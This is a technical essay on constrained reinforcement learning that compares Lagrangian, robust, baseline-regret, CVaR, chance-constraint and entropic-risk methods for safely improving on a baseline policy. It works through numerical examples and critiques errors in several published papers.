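The penalty is also very severe. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and e = 0.1, it is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.9. An action that earns the highest possible reward then counts for only 0.1, and one that earns 0.8 counts as a loss. If e is 0.1 everywhere, the penalties add up to 9 over a whole run. No policy can earn more than 10, so no new policy can replace a baseline that earns more than 1. Getting e down to 0.1 takes 2,700 visits to every pair, and cutting the penalty to 0.09 would take about 272,000 visits to each. At γ = 0.99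 and e = 0.1, the penalty is 9.9, nearly ten times the largest reward.

Chow and colleagues explain that the penalty is so large because it assumes that every state can lead to one with the highest conceivable value, which is rarely true. When rewards are never negative, half the penalty is enough, because an error of e moves at most e/2 of the probability from one state to another and state values range only from 0 to R_max/(1 − γ). The halved penalty is 0.45 in the example, which still rules out replacing any baseline that earns more than 5.5 out of 10.

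### One action for two systems

Chow and colleagues changed the augmented MDP so that the policy can no longer split in two. Its state is now a pair (x, y), where x is the state of the real system and y is the state of the simulator. At each step the policy chooses a single action based on both states and applies it to both systems. The reward is λr(x, a) + r(y, a). Since both systems receive the same action, the policy must trade off reward in one against reward in the other, and λ sets the weight on the real system's reward.

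The resulting policy depends on y, so deploying it requires running the simulator beside the real system and feeding it every action. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the policy harder to implement. At Pinterest, each real user would need a simulated user who is shown the same clips. Pairing also squares the number of states, from 1,000 to a million. Chow and colleagues give a running time per step that grows as |X|³ log|X|, the same as for a method that uses x alone, but substituting |X|² states into that formula gives growth of |X|⁶ log|X|.

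The pairing also causes a more basic problem, as a small example shows. A site has two equally common kinds of visitor, cooks and gardeners. A cooking clip earns 1 from a cook and 0 from a gardener, and a gardening clip does the reverse. Showing each visitor the right clip earns 1 per step. Suppose the simulator is perfect and the baseline earns 0.8 per step.

In the paired process, the real and imaginary visitors arrive independently, so half the time they want different clips. In every conflict, the policy serves the imaginary visitor if λ is below 1 and the real one if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 both choices are equally good, and the solution that just meets the threshold serves the real visitor in 60% of conflicts. Real visitors then yield 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 per step and imaginary ones 0.7. The resulting policy is exactly as good as the baseline, whereas solving the simulator, which is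 perfect here, would have earned 1.

The paired process doesn't reproduce the Lagrangian it was built from. In the original problem, f is the policy's return when it runs in the simulator and responds to the simulated user. In the paired process, the simulated user receives actions that the policy chose partly in response to another user.

### The worst model in place of the true one

The x half of the pair still follows unknown probabilities. Chow and colleagues replace the true model with the worst one in the uncertainty set and solve

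min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of min over models M of L_M(π, λ),

where L_M is the Lagrangian with M in the place of the real system. The true model belongs to the set, so the worst value can't be higher than the true one, and the solution is a lower bound on the true dual problem. One inequality in the printed derivation (step b, under equation 6) points the other way. The accompanying text claims a lower bound and the reason given supports one, so this looks like a misprint.

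A lower bound of this kind implies at most that some safe policy exists, and the analyst already has one in the baseline. The guarantee for a particular policy comes from a saddle point, which is a policy π₀ and a multiplier λ* such that π₀ scores highest at λ* and λ* gives π₀ its lowest score. If π₀ fell short of b in some model, raising λ would lower its score further, so λ* could not be the multiplier that gives the lowest score. Therefore π₀ reaches b in every model in the set, including the true one.

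Both papers look for this point by alternating two steps. They solve for the best policy at the current λ, then update

λ ← max{0, λ − α × (pessimistic return − b)}.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh use the penalised return as the pessimistic return, and Chow and colleagues use the worst-case return. The difference in brackets is the slope of the dual function, so the update moves λ downhill. The step sizes α must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on. In the four-policy example, starting from λ = 0, the solver picks A, which misses the threshold by 6, and λ rises to 0.6. The solver picks A again, and λ rises to 0.9. It then picks C, which exceeds the threshold by 1, and λ drops to 0.867, already close to the optimum of 0.857. Both algorithms keep a new λ only if the dual function is no higher there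 than at the best λ so far.

Chow and colleagues prove that λ converges and then treat the best policy at the final λ as the saddle point's policy. This doesn't follow, because a policy can be among the best at the optimal λ and still miss the threshold, as A does in the four-policy example. Their algorithm returns the baseline if no saddle point exists, but it doesn't check a policy's worst-case return before outputting it. Adding that check would be simple, since their other methods already have it.

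(The 2014 paper has a slip of its own in its convergence theorem, which puts the simulator's unpenalised return in both the objective and the constraint. Read literally, that makes the constraint redundant. The update rule does contain the penalty, so the theorem probably should too.)

### What Theorem 7 and Proposition 8 guarantee

Chow and colleagues compare the Lagrangian method with a simpler one, the robust method, which maximises the worst-case return over the uncertainty set and accepts the resulting policy if that return exceeds the baseline's true return. The robust method is never more pessimistic than the reward penalty, and often much less so. With e = 0.1, the worst model can shift only 0.05 of the probability from the best next state to the worst. If those two states differ in value by 1, this lowers the return by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 per step, a twentieth of the 0.9 penalty.

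The first of Theorem 7's two claims about the Lagrangian method is that any policy the algorithm returns is safe. This holds if the algorithm has found a true saddle point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists, and in robust problems it may not. A safe policy is also not necessarily an improvement, since the algorithm may return the baseline.

The theorem also gives a false bound on how much real return the policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Under this bound, the loss is at most the smaller of the baseline's own loss and 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the average error along the best policy's path. The proof sets the weight on the simulator's return to zero, "without loss of generality". That removes the nominal return from the Lagrangian and leaves the robust method, so the proof does not cover the policy that the Lagrangian method returns. The cooks and gardeners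 example is a counterexample, because the simulator is perfect and the bound is therefore zero, but the policy loses 0.2 per step.

Proposition 8 is meant to justify the extra computation. Chow and colleagues say that whenever the robust method finds a safe policy other than the baseline, the Lagrangian method does as well, and that the converse sometimes fails. Their proof addresses only the first half. The second half can't be true in any useful sense, because both methods require the same thing, a worst-case return at least equal to the baseline's true return. The robust method picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. If that policy fails, every other policy fails too. (The only exception is an exact tie, which the robust method rejects.)

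So the Lagrangian method doesn't accept new policies more often. It may choose a different policy, one with less surplus worst-case return but a higher simulated return. In the four-policy example, with g as the worst-case return, the robust method picks D, which returns 11 in the simulator and 12 in the worst case. The Lagrangian solution is the mixture of A and C, which returns 14.857 in the simulator and 10 in the worst case. The manager's preference between them should depend on her attitude to risk.

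Experiments could have shown whether the exchange is worthwhile, but Chow and colleagues leave the Lagrangian algorithm out of the plot for their numerical example and don't explain why. Although they describe the example as a proof of concept for all their algorithms, the plot covers the simulator's best policy, the reward-adjusted MDP, the robust method and a fourth method that falls back on the baseline state by state.

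### Better in every model, and still rejected

All of these tests compare the new policy's worst-case return with the baseline's true return. Chow and colleagues point out that such a comparison can reject a policy that beats the baseline in every model. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, both policies pass through a poorly understood state that yields either −10 or +10, depending on which model is true. The new policy earns one unit more than the baseline on the way there.

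| | Return if the bad model is true | Return if the good model is true |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −10 | 10 |
| New policy | −9 | 11 |

The new policy beats the baseline by 1 under either model. If the good model is true, the analyst knows from experience that the baseline earns 10, compares this with the new policy's worst case of −9, and rejects the new policy. The new policy passes only if the bad model is true. The test also ignores the fact that the baseline's known return of 10 rules out the bad model. The uncertainty set still includes that model because the set limits the error of each state and action separately and doesn't use the baseline's total return.

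The robust method's tests also accept or reject a policy for the whole system. Suppose half of all users start in a part of the system that the simulator models well and half in a part that it models badly, with no traffic between the two. A sensible approach would optimise the policy in the first part and keep the baseline in the second. But pessimism about the second part can make the robust method reject the whole policy, including the changes in the first part.

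### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues solved both problems by changing the objective. They choose the policy π that maximises

min over models M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_B, M)],

which is the smallest improvement over the baseline in any plausible model. They call this minimising robust baseline regret. It uses the same model-by-model comparison as the coin-toss example in the first section, but as the quantity to be maximised instead of a constraint, so there is no multiplier to find. The baseline itself always scores zero, so the best policy never scores below zero, and it is safe whenever the true model is in the set. The analyst needs to know what the baseline does but not what it earns. In the table above, the new policy scores 1.

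The best policy may have to randomise, as in the coin-toss example. Petrik and colleagues prove that no constant factor bounds the loss from using only deterministic policies.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is scoring a single one. One policy's worst-case return is easy to find because the worst next-state probabilities can be worked out state by state. Regret is harder to compute because a single model has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and a change that hurts one may also hurt the other. Petrik and colleagues prove the hardness by translating logical formulas into such problems. Choosing a model amounts to choosing true or false for each variable, and the difference in returns reaches a certain value only if some choice makes the formula true. An efficient algorithm for robust baseline regret would therefore decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

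The problem becomes easy if the simulator is exact for the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, so maximising the improvement is the same as maximising the worst-case return, which the robust method does in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues approximate the general problem by setting e to zero for the baseline's actions, regardless of the data, and solving the resulting robust problem. The policy tends to keep the baseline's action where the alternatives are uncertain, because that action looks better by comparison, and improves on it where the data are good.

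The argument for the approximation is that the baseline usually generated the data, so its actions are well recorded, and that errors often affect both policies alike. This is reasonable, but the approximation loses the guarantee, because the reduced uncertainty set may not contain the true model if the simulator is wrong about the baseline's actions.

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on two problems, averaging 40 runs on the first and 5 on the second. One was a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows that loosely imitates customers on a website. Rewards depend only on the column, but attempts to change column fail 90% of the time in one row and 20% or 30% of the time in the others. The baseline was the best policy that ignores the row. With few samples, the simulator's best policy did much worse than the baseline. The reward-adjusted MDP was safe but, in their words, "extremely conservative".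 The approximation stayed safe and improved clearly on the baseline even when data were scarce and the other methods were of little use. A uniformly random policy had collected the data, so the data covered the baseline's actions no better than any others, and the first of the two defences didn't apply.

The other problem was buying and selling electricity with a battery. The physics of the battery is well understood, so the only uncertainty was in how the price moves among 10 levels. The baseline was the best policy for a cruder model with 3 price levels. High prices were rare in the data, which left some states much less certain than others. The approximation did best in most cases, though an average of five runs is weak evidence. This comparison also left out the Lagrangian method.

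## The attitude to risk that a multiplier encodes

On the four policies, the robust method picks D and the Lagrangian method picks a mixture of A and C, so choosing between the methods means taking an attitude to risk. When λ is fixed, the constant −λb can be dropped, leaving the ordinary objective f(π) + λg(π). The multiplier encodes the attitude to risk of a person who would maximise this objective. That attitude depends more on what g measures than on the size of λ.

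### Expected return in a known model

Suppose the analyst knows the model, and each run yields a nominal return X and a guarded return Y. If g is the expected value of Y, the objective is

E[X] + λE[Y] = E[X + λY].

The relaxed objective depends only on average returns. Getting 5 units of the guarded return in every run counts the same, at every λ, as getting 0 or 10 with equal probability. The multiplier sets the exchange rate between the two returns and does not penalize variation between runs.

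Raising λ can even favour the more variable policy. The new recommender in the first section averages 2.7 saves per session against the baseline's steady 2, although one user in ten leaves without a save. If g is expected saves, each extra unit of λ adds 0.7 to the new recommender's score relative to the baseline's. A manager who raises λ out of concern for the users who save nothing therefore shifts the comparison further towards the new recommender.

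Averaging over several models doesn't change this. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) replaces the worst model in the uncertainty set with an average over the set, weighted by a prior belief about how likely each model is. Putting more of the prior on pessimistic models makes the policy more cautious because bad outcomes get more probability, but it adds no aversion to risk itself.

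### The worst plausible model

Now let f be the return in the simulator and g the lowest expected return in the uncertainty set. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ doesn't affect which policy wins, and gives

[1/(1 + λ)] × simulator return + [λ/(1 + λ)] × worst-case return.

At λ = 6/7, the multiplier in the four-policy example, the worst case has 46% of the weight, and at λ = 3 it has 75%. These percentages are meaningful only if both returns are in the same units. As λ grows without limit, only the worst case counts, and the problem becomes the one that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as a zero-sum game against an adversary who picks the transition probabilities.

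The constrained version is much older than reinforcement learning. Abraham Wald's minimax rule picks the statistical procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. In *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed allowing any procedure whose largest expected loss exceeds that minimum by no more than a set amount, then choosing the one with the lowest average loss under a prior guessed from experience. In the four-policy example, the best worst-case return is D's 12, so a threshold of 10 amounts to an allowance of 2. However, Hodges and Lehmann measured their threshold from the best attainable worst case, not from a policy already in use.

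Ellsberg (1961) arrived at the weighted average by thinking about how people choose, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for a correct bet on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second that it is less likely.

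Ellsberg's rule scores each bet by a weighted average of its expected payoff under the best estimate and its lowest expected payoff under any distribution that seems reasonable. If the best estimate is 30 black balls, bets on red and black are both worth about $33, but black could be worth nothing, while the value of red is fixed. "Black or yellow" is worth $67 whatever the proportion, and "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33. Any positive weight on the minimum therefore reproduces both choices. Ellsberg treated the weight on the estimate as the person's confidence in it. Here that weight is 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 6/7 corresponds to a confidence of 54%.

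This is an aversion to uncertainty about which model is correct. It does nothing for the tenth user, whose bad session is due to chance and could happen even if the model were known. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) also observes that optimising for the worst case often produces overly conservative policies. A single bad model determines the worst case, however implausible that model is.

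In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) took the worst case in both the objective and the constraint, which gives no weight to the return in the simulator itself. The worst model for one return may not be the worst for the other, so the sum can combine two worst cases that can't happen together. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar acknowledge this and suggest evaluating both returns in one of the two models, depending on which return matters more. Their only experiment, on ordering stock under random demand, gave a higher average return with the constraint than without it. They plotted only returns, so the plot doesn't show whether the policy kept within its budget.

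### A cap on the probability of falling short

A chance constraint requires that a run's return X reach b with at least a stated probability. The guarded quantity is then P(X ≥ b), which is the average of a variable equal to 1 in runs that reach b and 0 in the rest. With λ fixed, the objective is

E[X + λ × (1 if X ≥ b, otherwise 0)].

A run is worth its return, plus a bonus of λ if it reaches the threshold b. Economists would call this a utility function with a jump of λ at b and a slope of 1 everywhere else.

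Just below the threshold, the jump can make a gamble score higher than a sure return with a much better average. Suppose b = 10 and λ = 10. A sure return of 9.5 is worth 9.5. An even gamble on 0 or 10.5 is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (10.5 + 10) = 10.25, although its average return is only 5.25. A requirement introduced for safety therefore favors risking the entire return to make up a shortfall of half a unit.

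Whether the policy should gamble depends on how the run has gone so far, so it needs that information. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on the run's history. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) add the remaining cost budget to the state and apply a penalty of λ at the end of any run that has used it up. *R2L* (2025) adds the return that a run still has to earn, but it maximises only the probability of reaching the threshold and leaves average return out of the objective. The chance-constrained objective approaches the same goal as λ grows.

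Once a run can no longer reach the threshold, the policy can't earn the bonus, so λ no longer influences its actions. The effect is starkest in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), which counts a run as safe only if every step is safe. After one unsafe step, the optimal controller minimises only operating costs for the rest of the run. This may be acceptable when the threshold is a sales target, but it is alarming for a robot working near people.

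### The average of the worst runs

CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of runs, takes account of how bad the bad runs are. A standard formula writes it as

CVaR = max over ν of { ν − (1/α) × E[max(0, ν − X)] }.

The best ν is the return that a fraction α of runs fall below. Putting this into the Lagrangian shows that, for a given ν, a run with return x is worth

x − (λ/α) × max(0, ν − x),

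plus a constant. The slope is 1 above the cut-off ν and 1 + λ/α below it. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, a unit lost in the tail counts eleven times as much as a unit lost elsewhere, and the worst tenth of runs makes up 55% of the weight in the score.

Raising λ now has the effect the worried manager hoped for. The steady baseline scores 2 + 2λ, because its worst tenth of sessions also averages 2. The new recommender scores 2.7 at any λ, because its worst tenth averages 0. The baseline therefore scores higher once λ exceeds 0.35.

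Unlike the threshold b, the cut-off ν is a quantile of the policy's own returns. It moves whenever the policy changes, so the algorithm has to search for it during training. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trains four-legged robots to maximise expected return subject to a floor on CVaR. Its update raises the cut-off when fewer than a fraction α of runs fall below it and lowers it when more do. Only the runs below the cut-off carry much information about the tail, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts their effective number at α times the total, or about fifty in a thousand runs when α is 5%.

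A tempting shortcut is to compute the CVaR separately for each situation and average the results. Suppose half of all runs start where the cost is always 0 and the other half where it is always 10. The two CVaRs average 5, but the worst tenth of all runs costs 10. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) compared several methods on simulated robots that have to avoid obstacles, and one of them, WCSAC-Dist, took this shortcut. It earned the highest rewards but exceeded the cost limits. (Drawing a whole policy at random has a similar effect on the tail, which is one way that risk constraints create duality gaps.)

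### Experiments with constraints on the tail

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues tested CVaR and chance constraints on a buyer who has 20 periods to make a purchase. The price doubles or halves at random each period, and waiting costs a little. The CVaR constraint required the average cost of the worst 5% of runs to be at most 3, and the chance constraint allowed at most 5% of runs to cost 3 or more. They trained the buyer with policy gradient algorithms, which learn from the total costs of complete runs, and actor-critic algorithms, which also learn to predict future costs.

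| Training method | Mean cost | Cost at the 95th percentile | Mean cost of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

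With actor-critic training, the chance constraint brought the 95th percentile below 3 but gave the worst 5% of runs a higher cost than they had with no constraint. The constraint does not discourage this, because it counts a run with a cost of 3.01 and one with a cost of 10 as the same failure. But the CVaR-constrained policy is better in all three columns, so the chance-constrained training must also have stopped at a poor solution.

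The policy-gradient method with a CVaR constraint erred in the other direction, by being too cautious. The limit was 3 and the policy's worst runs averaged 2.000, so it gave up performance for more caution than the constraint required. By complementary slackness, an optimal policy leaves a gap below the limit only when the multiplier is zero. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to a local optimum and say that other experiments in the field have the same problem. In that case the trained policy is more risk-averse than the requirement, and its behaviour is a poor guide to what the requirement implies.

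(The printed set-up also has a problem. It gives the purchase price as at least 5, which doesn't fit mean costs near 1. If 5 is meant to be a cap, buying at once at the starting price of 1 beats every policy in the table.)

The second test used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website. The policy chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps, and the constraint required a CVaR of at least 0.12 clicks. With actor-critic training, the constraint raised the reported CVaR from 0 to 0.137 clicks and cut the mean from 0.581 to 0.253. With policy-gradient training, CVaR rose from 0.037 to 0.126 and the mean fell from 0.396 to 0.287.

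These CVaRs make sense as averages over the lowest 95% of visitors, but not over the worst 5%, which is how the paper defines them. At a mean of 0.253 clicks, more than half of all visitors never click, so the worst 5% must average exactly zero. If the CVaRs cover the lowest 95%, the unconstrained actor-critic policy got all its clicks from the keenest 5%, and the constraint spread clicks over more people but lost over half of the clicks. That is different from the guaranteed worst-case revenue that the paper claims.

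More recent work has looked for versions that are easier to compute. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the rewards of single steps, pooled over time, instead of to the returns of whole runs. For a fixed multiplier and cut-off, this changes only the reward for each step, so any standard solver can solve the resulting problem without tracking a running total.

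However, the change alters the attitude to risk. Suppose a run has ten steps. One policy earns 1 on nine steps of every run and 0 on the other. Another earns 1 on every step in nine runs out of ten and 0 on every step in the tenth. Ignoring discounting, a tenth of all steps earn nothing under either policy, so the two policies have the same CVaR per step. But the worst tenth of runs earns an average total of 9 under the first policy and 0 under the second. A manager who cares about users whose whole session goes badly needs to calculate CVaR over whole runs.

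Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues tested their method on four navigation tasks with the simplest robot in a standard benchmark, adding random noise to its actions. They compared it with an ordinary learner that had no constraint, averaging the last ten episodes:

| Task | Violations without constraint | Violations with CVaR constraint | Reward without constraint | Reward with CVaR constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
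| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

Zero violations is an impressive result, but on the button task the robot gave up nearly 90% of its reward to achieve it. The comparison doesn't include a learner with a limit on average violations, so it can't separate the effect of CVaR from the effect of having any constraint. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues do note that none of the constrained methods in the benchmark's published results reached exactly zero violations.

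### Variance and exponential penalties

One could instead cap the variance of the return, but this is a strange choice for anyone who wants to beat a baseline, because it can favour the baseline over a policy that is never worse. The objective at a fixed λ is E[X] − λ × Var(X), which penalises returns above the mean as much as those equally far below it. Suppose the baseline yields 1 save in every session, while a new policy yields 1 save in nine sessions out of ten and 11 in the tenth. The new policy has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, so it scores 2 − 9λ against the baseline's 1, and the baseline scores higher for any λ above 1/9. The other objectives in this section never rank such a policy below the baseline, because each of them gives a run a higher value when its return is higher.

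The entropic risk measure avoids the problem. For a risk-aversion parameter κ > 0 it is

−(1/κ) × ln E[e^(−κX)].

When κ is small, the measure is close to the mean minus κ/2 times the variance. With κ = 0.1, a coin toss for 0 or 10 is worth 3.80, compared with a mean of 5. Requiring the measure to be at least b is the same as requiring E[e^(−κX)] ≤ e^(−κb). With the constraint in that form, a run with return x is worth x − λe^(−κx), and the slope is 1 + κλe^(−κx). With κ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the slope is 1.01 at a return of 5, 1.9 at 0 and 82 at −5. There is no cut-off, but terrible runs quickly outweigh everything else. Because κ is measured per unit of return, anyone who changes the units must rescale κ to keep the same attitude to risk.

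Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, illustrate the measure with a choice among three assets. The first has returns that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second has returns that average 4 with a standard deviation of 6. The third has Pareto-distributed returns that average 3, never fall below 1 and are occasionally very large. A learner that maximised the mean put everything into the second asset, while the learner with the entropic constraint put everything into the Pareto asset. A learner with a variance penalty would have rejected the Pareto asset at any positive λ, because its rare, very large returns make its variance infinite.

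(The constraint term in their printed Lagrangian has the wrong sign, which would reward low returns. The gradient and the pseudo-code repeat the error, but the learned policies are cautious, so the actual program presumably had it right.)

### The same measures over uncertain models

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik designed their constraint for uncertainty about the model. They compute a policy's expected return in each plausible model and apply the entropic measure to the spread of those expectations. In one of their tests, balancing a pole on a cart, the motion is deterministic but the learner doesn't know the model exactly. A method averse to variation between runs left the variance as high as a risk-neutral method did, while one averse to variation between models cut it by more than half and kept the average return close to the risk-neutral one.

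Researchers call such methods soft-robust because they give the worst models heavy weight without considering only the worst one. CVaR works the same way. Suppose ten models are equally plausible, and a policy returns 12 in nine of them and 4 in the other. The average return is 11.2 and the worst is 4, while CVaR at the 20% level averages the returns in the two worst models and gives 8. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a soft-robust objective based on CVaR is itself a worst case over a set of probability weightings of the models. In this example, the set allows any model's probability to rise from 10% to at most 50%, so the worst weighting gives ½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 8.

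The adversary can also be allowed to choose any model, with a penalty for moving away from the simulator. If the penalty is 1/κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, the result is the entropic measure. For the coin toss with κ = 0.1, the adversary's best choice is to raise the chance of getting 0 from 50% to 73%. This lowers the mean to 2.69 and incurs a penalty of 1.11, which add up to the same 3.80. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) establishes an equivalence of this kind for Markov decision processes. Dislike of chance in a known model and distrust of the model can therefore produce the same objective, and nobody could tell them apart from the policy or λ.

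*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) puts both kinds of uncertainty into one CVaR constraint by drawing a model from a prior belief and then a run from that model. Each unit of loss beyond the cut-off carries an extra penalty of λ/α, as before. On simulated walking and hopping robots, the resulting policies did better in the worst case than policies trained for the average case, and better on average than policies trained for the worst case.

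### Why λ* is not a risk preference

The fixed λ used so far describes a definite attitude to risk. A constraint instead fixes b, and λ* follows from the problem. Its value depends on b, the data and the available policies, and the last two have nothing to do with the manager's taste for risk. A solution with λ* = 6/7 therefore does not show that she puts 46% of the weight on the worst case.

More data can raise the multiplier's weight on the worst case, whereas in Ellsberg's rule it should, if anything, raise confidence in the estimate and shift weight away from the worst case. Suppose more records raise policy A's worst-case return from 4 to 8 and change nothing else. A now scores 20 − 2λ, which equals C's score of 14 + λ at λ = 2. The weight on the worst case rises from 46% to 67%, although the manager still asks for 10 and the analyst knows more than before. If further data raise A's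 worst case to 10, A meets the requirement on its own, and λ* and the weight both drop to zero.

The ranking depends just as much on which policies are available. With A on the list, λ* is 6/7, and C scores 14.857 to E's 14.671. Without A, every remaining policy meets the threshold of 10, so the multiplier falls to zero and E wins with 14.5 against C's 14. Removing A therefore reverses the order of C and E, whereas a person with a stable preference for C over E would keep it after A was withdrawn.

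This happens because λ* measures how useful each policy is to the best mixture. C's spare unit of guarded return can make up for runs that follow A, but it has no such use once A is gone. Among single policies, the manager's own rule ranks E above C in both cases, because both meet the threshold and E has the higher nominal return.

Even so, her rule doesn't correspond to any utility function once mixtures are allowed. She prefers a mixture that follows A in one run out of seven and C in the other six to C alone, because the mixture returns more in the simulator and still averages 10. Yet she would choose C over A if those were the only two choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers C to A must also prefer C to the mixture, since the mixture only replaces C with A in some runs.

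### A floor instead of a utility function

A defender of the constraint can reply that an institution may not want a utility function. A pension fund has to cover its liabilities, and a supplier has to deliver what it has contracted to supply. A board can set a floor and leave the rest to its staff without agreeing on how much every outcome is worth. Economists have studied such "safety-first" rules since the 1950s. A. D. Roy proposed minimising the probability of falling below a disaster level, and Lester Telser proposed maximising expected return subject to a cap on that probability, which is a chance constraint. Research on aspiration levels similarly assumes that people value reaching a target for its own sake.

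The reply is convincing when missing the threshold has a real consequence. If missing it triggers a fine of 10, then a utility function with a jump of 10 is correct, and the gamble on 0 or 10.5 is a sensible response to a badly designed fine. The analyst should then set λ to the size of the fine instead of solving for it.

It is less convincing when the threshold is just the baseline's return, because usually nothing special happens there. The manager picked that level because she could measure and defend it. She would probably accept a slightly lower level for a large enough gain, but the constraint rules that out. In the earlier example with f = 10x and g = 10 − 10x², a threshold of 9.99 has a multiplier of 15.8, which would put 94% of the weight on the worst case if g were the worst-case return. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 would raise the best nominal return by about 40%, from 0.316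 to 0.447. The manager should see that figure before deciding whether to insist on the threshold.

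## How the multiplier is chosen

Once the manager states a threshold, someone has to find the multiplier that enforces it. Methods for finding it differ mainly in how many policies they train, from hundreds down to one. Most experiments on these methods limit a cost instead of requiring a minimum return, which is the same problem with g equal to minus the cost and b equal to minus the limit.

### Trying fixed weights

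The simplest procedure is to train a policy at each of several weights, measure both returns, and keep the policy with the highest nominal return among those that meet the threshold. It needs no new software, but every weight takes a full training run, or several if the results vary from run to run.

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tried enough weights to plot whole curves. A simulated robot had to complete four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) with a cost limit of 25 for collisions and similar hazards. The researchers tried 25 weights on each task, with ten runs per weight and ten million steps per run, or 2.5 billion steps per task.

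The cost curve crossed the limit at a different weight in each task. This weight rose with difficulty over the first three tasks but dropped for Push, the hardest, so a weight that works on one task is a poor guide to the right weight for another. The return kept falling as the weight rose past the crossing point, and only weights close to that point gave a policy that met the limit and had a good return.

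They also found that return and cost traded off almost linearly on these tasks, which may explain some of this sensitivity. Suppose each extra unit of guarded return lowers the nominal return by the same amount s. Then f + λg is largest at one end of the line when λ is below s and at the other end when λ is above s. A small change in λ around s moves the best policy from one extreme to the other, and no value of λ makes an intermediate policy uniquely best.

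Trying many values of λ takes much less compute if λ is applied to a policy that is already trained. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use a neural network whose input is the record of its earlier attempts at a task, which lets it adapt to new tasks without further training. A second output predicts the immediate cost of each action. They scale each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost), so one trained network can be used with any value of λ.

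Kwon and colleagues tested the weights 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 on training tasks in five environments. They set a cap at the largest weight up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its value at λ = 0. To choose a fixed weight, they looked at the values up to the cap whose return was not clearly lower than at λ = 0, and took the one with the fewest episodes over budget. (In one environment no weight qualified, so they took the one whose return came closest.)

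These rules give return priority over the threshold. In the example with four policies and a threshold of 10, λ = 0.3 selects policy A, with a nominal return of 20, and λ = 1 selects C, with 14, which is 70% of 20. The cap would therefore be 0.3. Every weight up to the cap selects A, whose guarded return is 4, so the rule excludes every weight that would select a policy meeting the requirement. That is reasonable for a designer who wants as much safety as possible while giving up at most a quarter of the return, but not for a manager who has set a minimum guarded return.

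### Bisection

If the analyst can solve exactly for the best policy at any λ, she can search far more efficiently, because raising λ never lowers the guarded return of the best policy. To see this, let π₁ be best at λ₁ and π₂ be best at a larger λ₂. Then

f(π₁) + λ₁g(π₁) ≥ f(π₂) + λ₁g(π₂),
f(π₂) + λ₂g(π₂) ≥ f(π₁) + λ₂g(π₁).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(g(π₂) − g(π₁)) ≥ 0, so g(π₂) is at least g(π₁).

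Bisection starts from an interval whose lower end gives a policy that misses the threshold and whose upper end gives one that meets it. The analyst solves the relaxed problem at the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still differ in this way. In the four-policy example, the earlier bound on λ* gives a starting interval from 0 to 6. The best policy meets the threshold at 3 and at 1.5. At 0.75 the best policy is A, which misses it, and at 1.125 the best policy is C, which meets it. After ten halvings the interval is about 0.006 wide.

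The search also identifies which policies to mix. A and C tie at λ* itself, but bisection ends with A at the lower end of the interval and C at the upper end. The analyst then only has to choose the probabilities, 1/7 and 6/7, that bring the average guarded return to 10.

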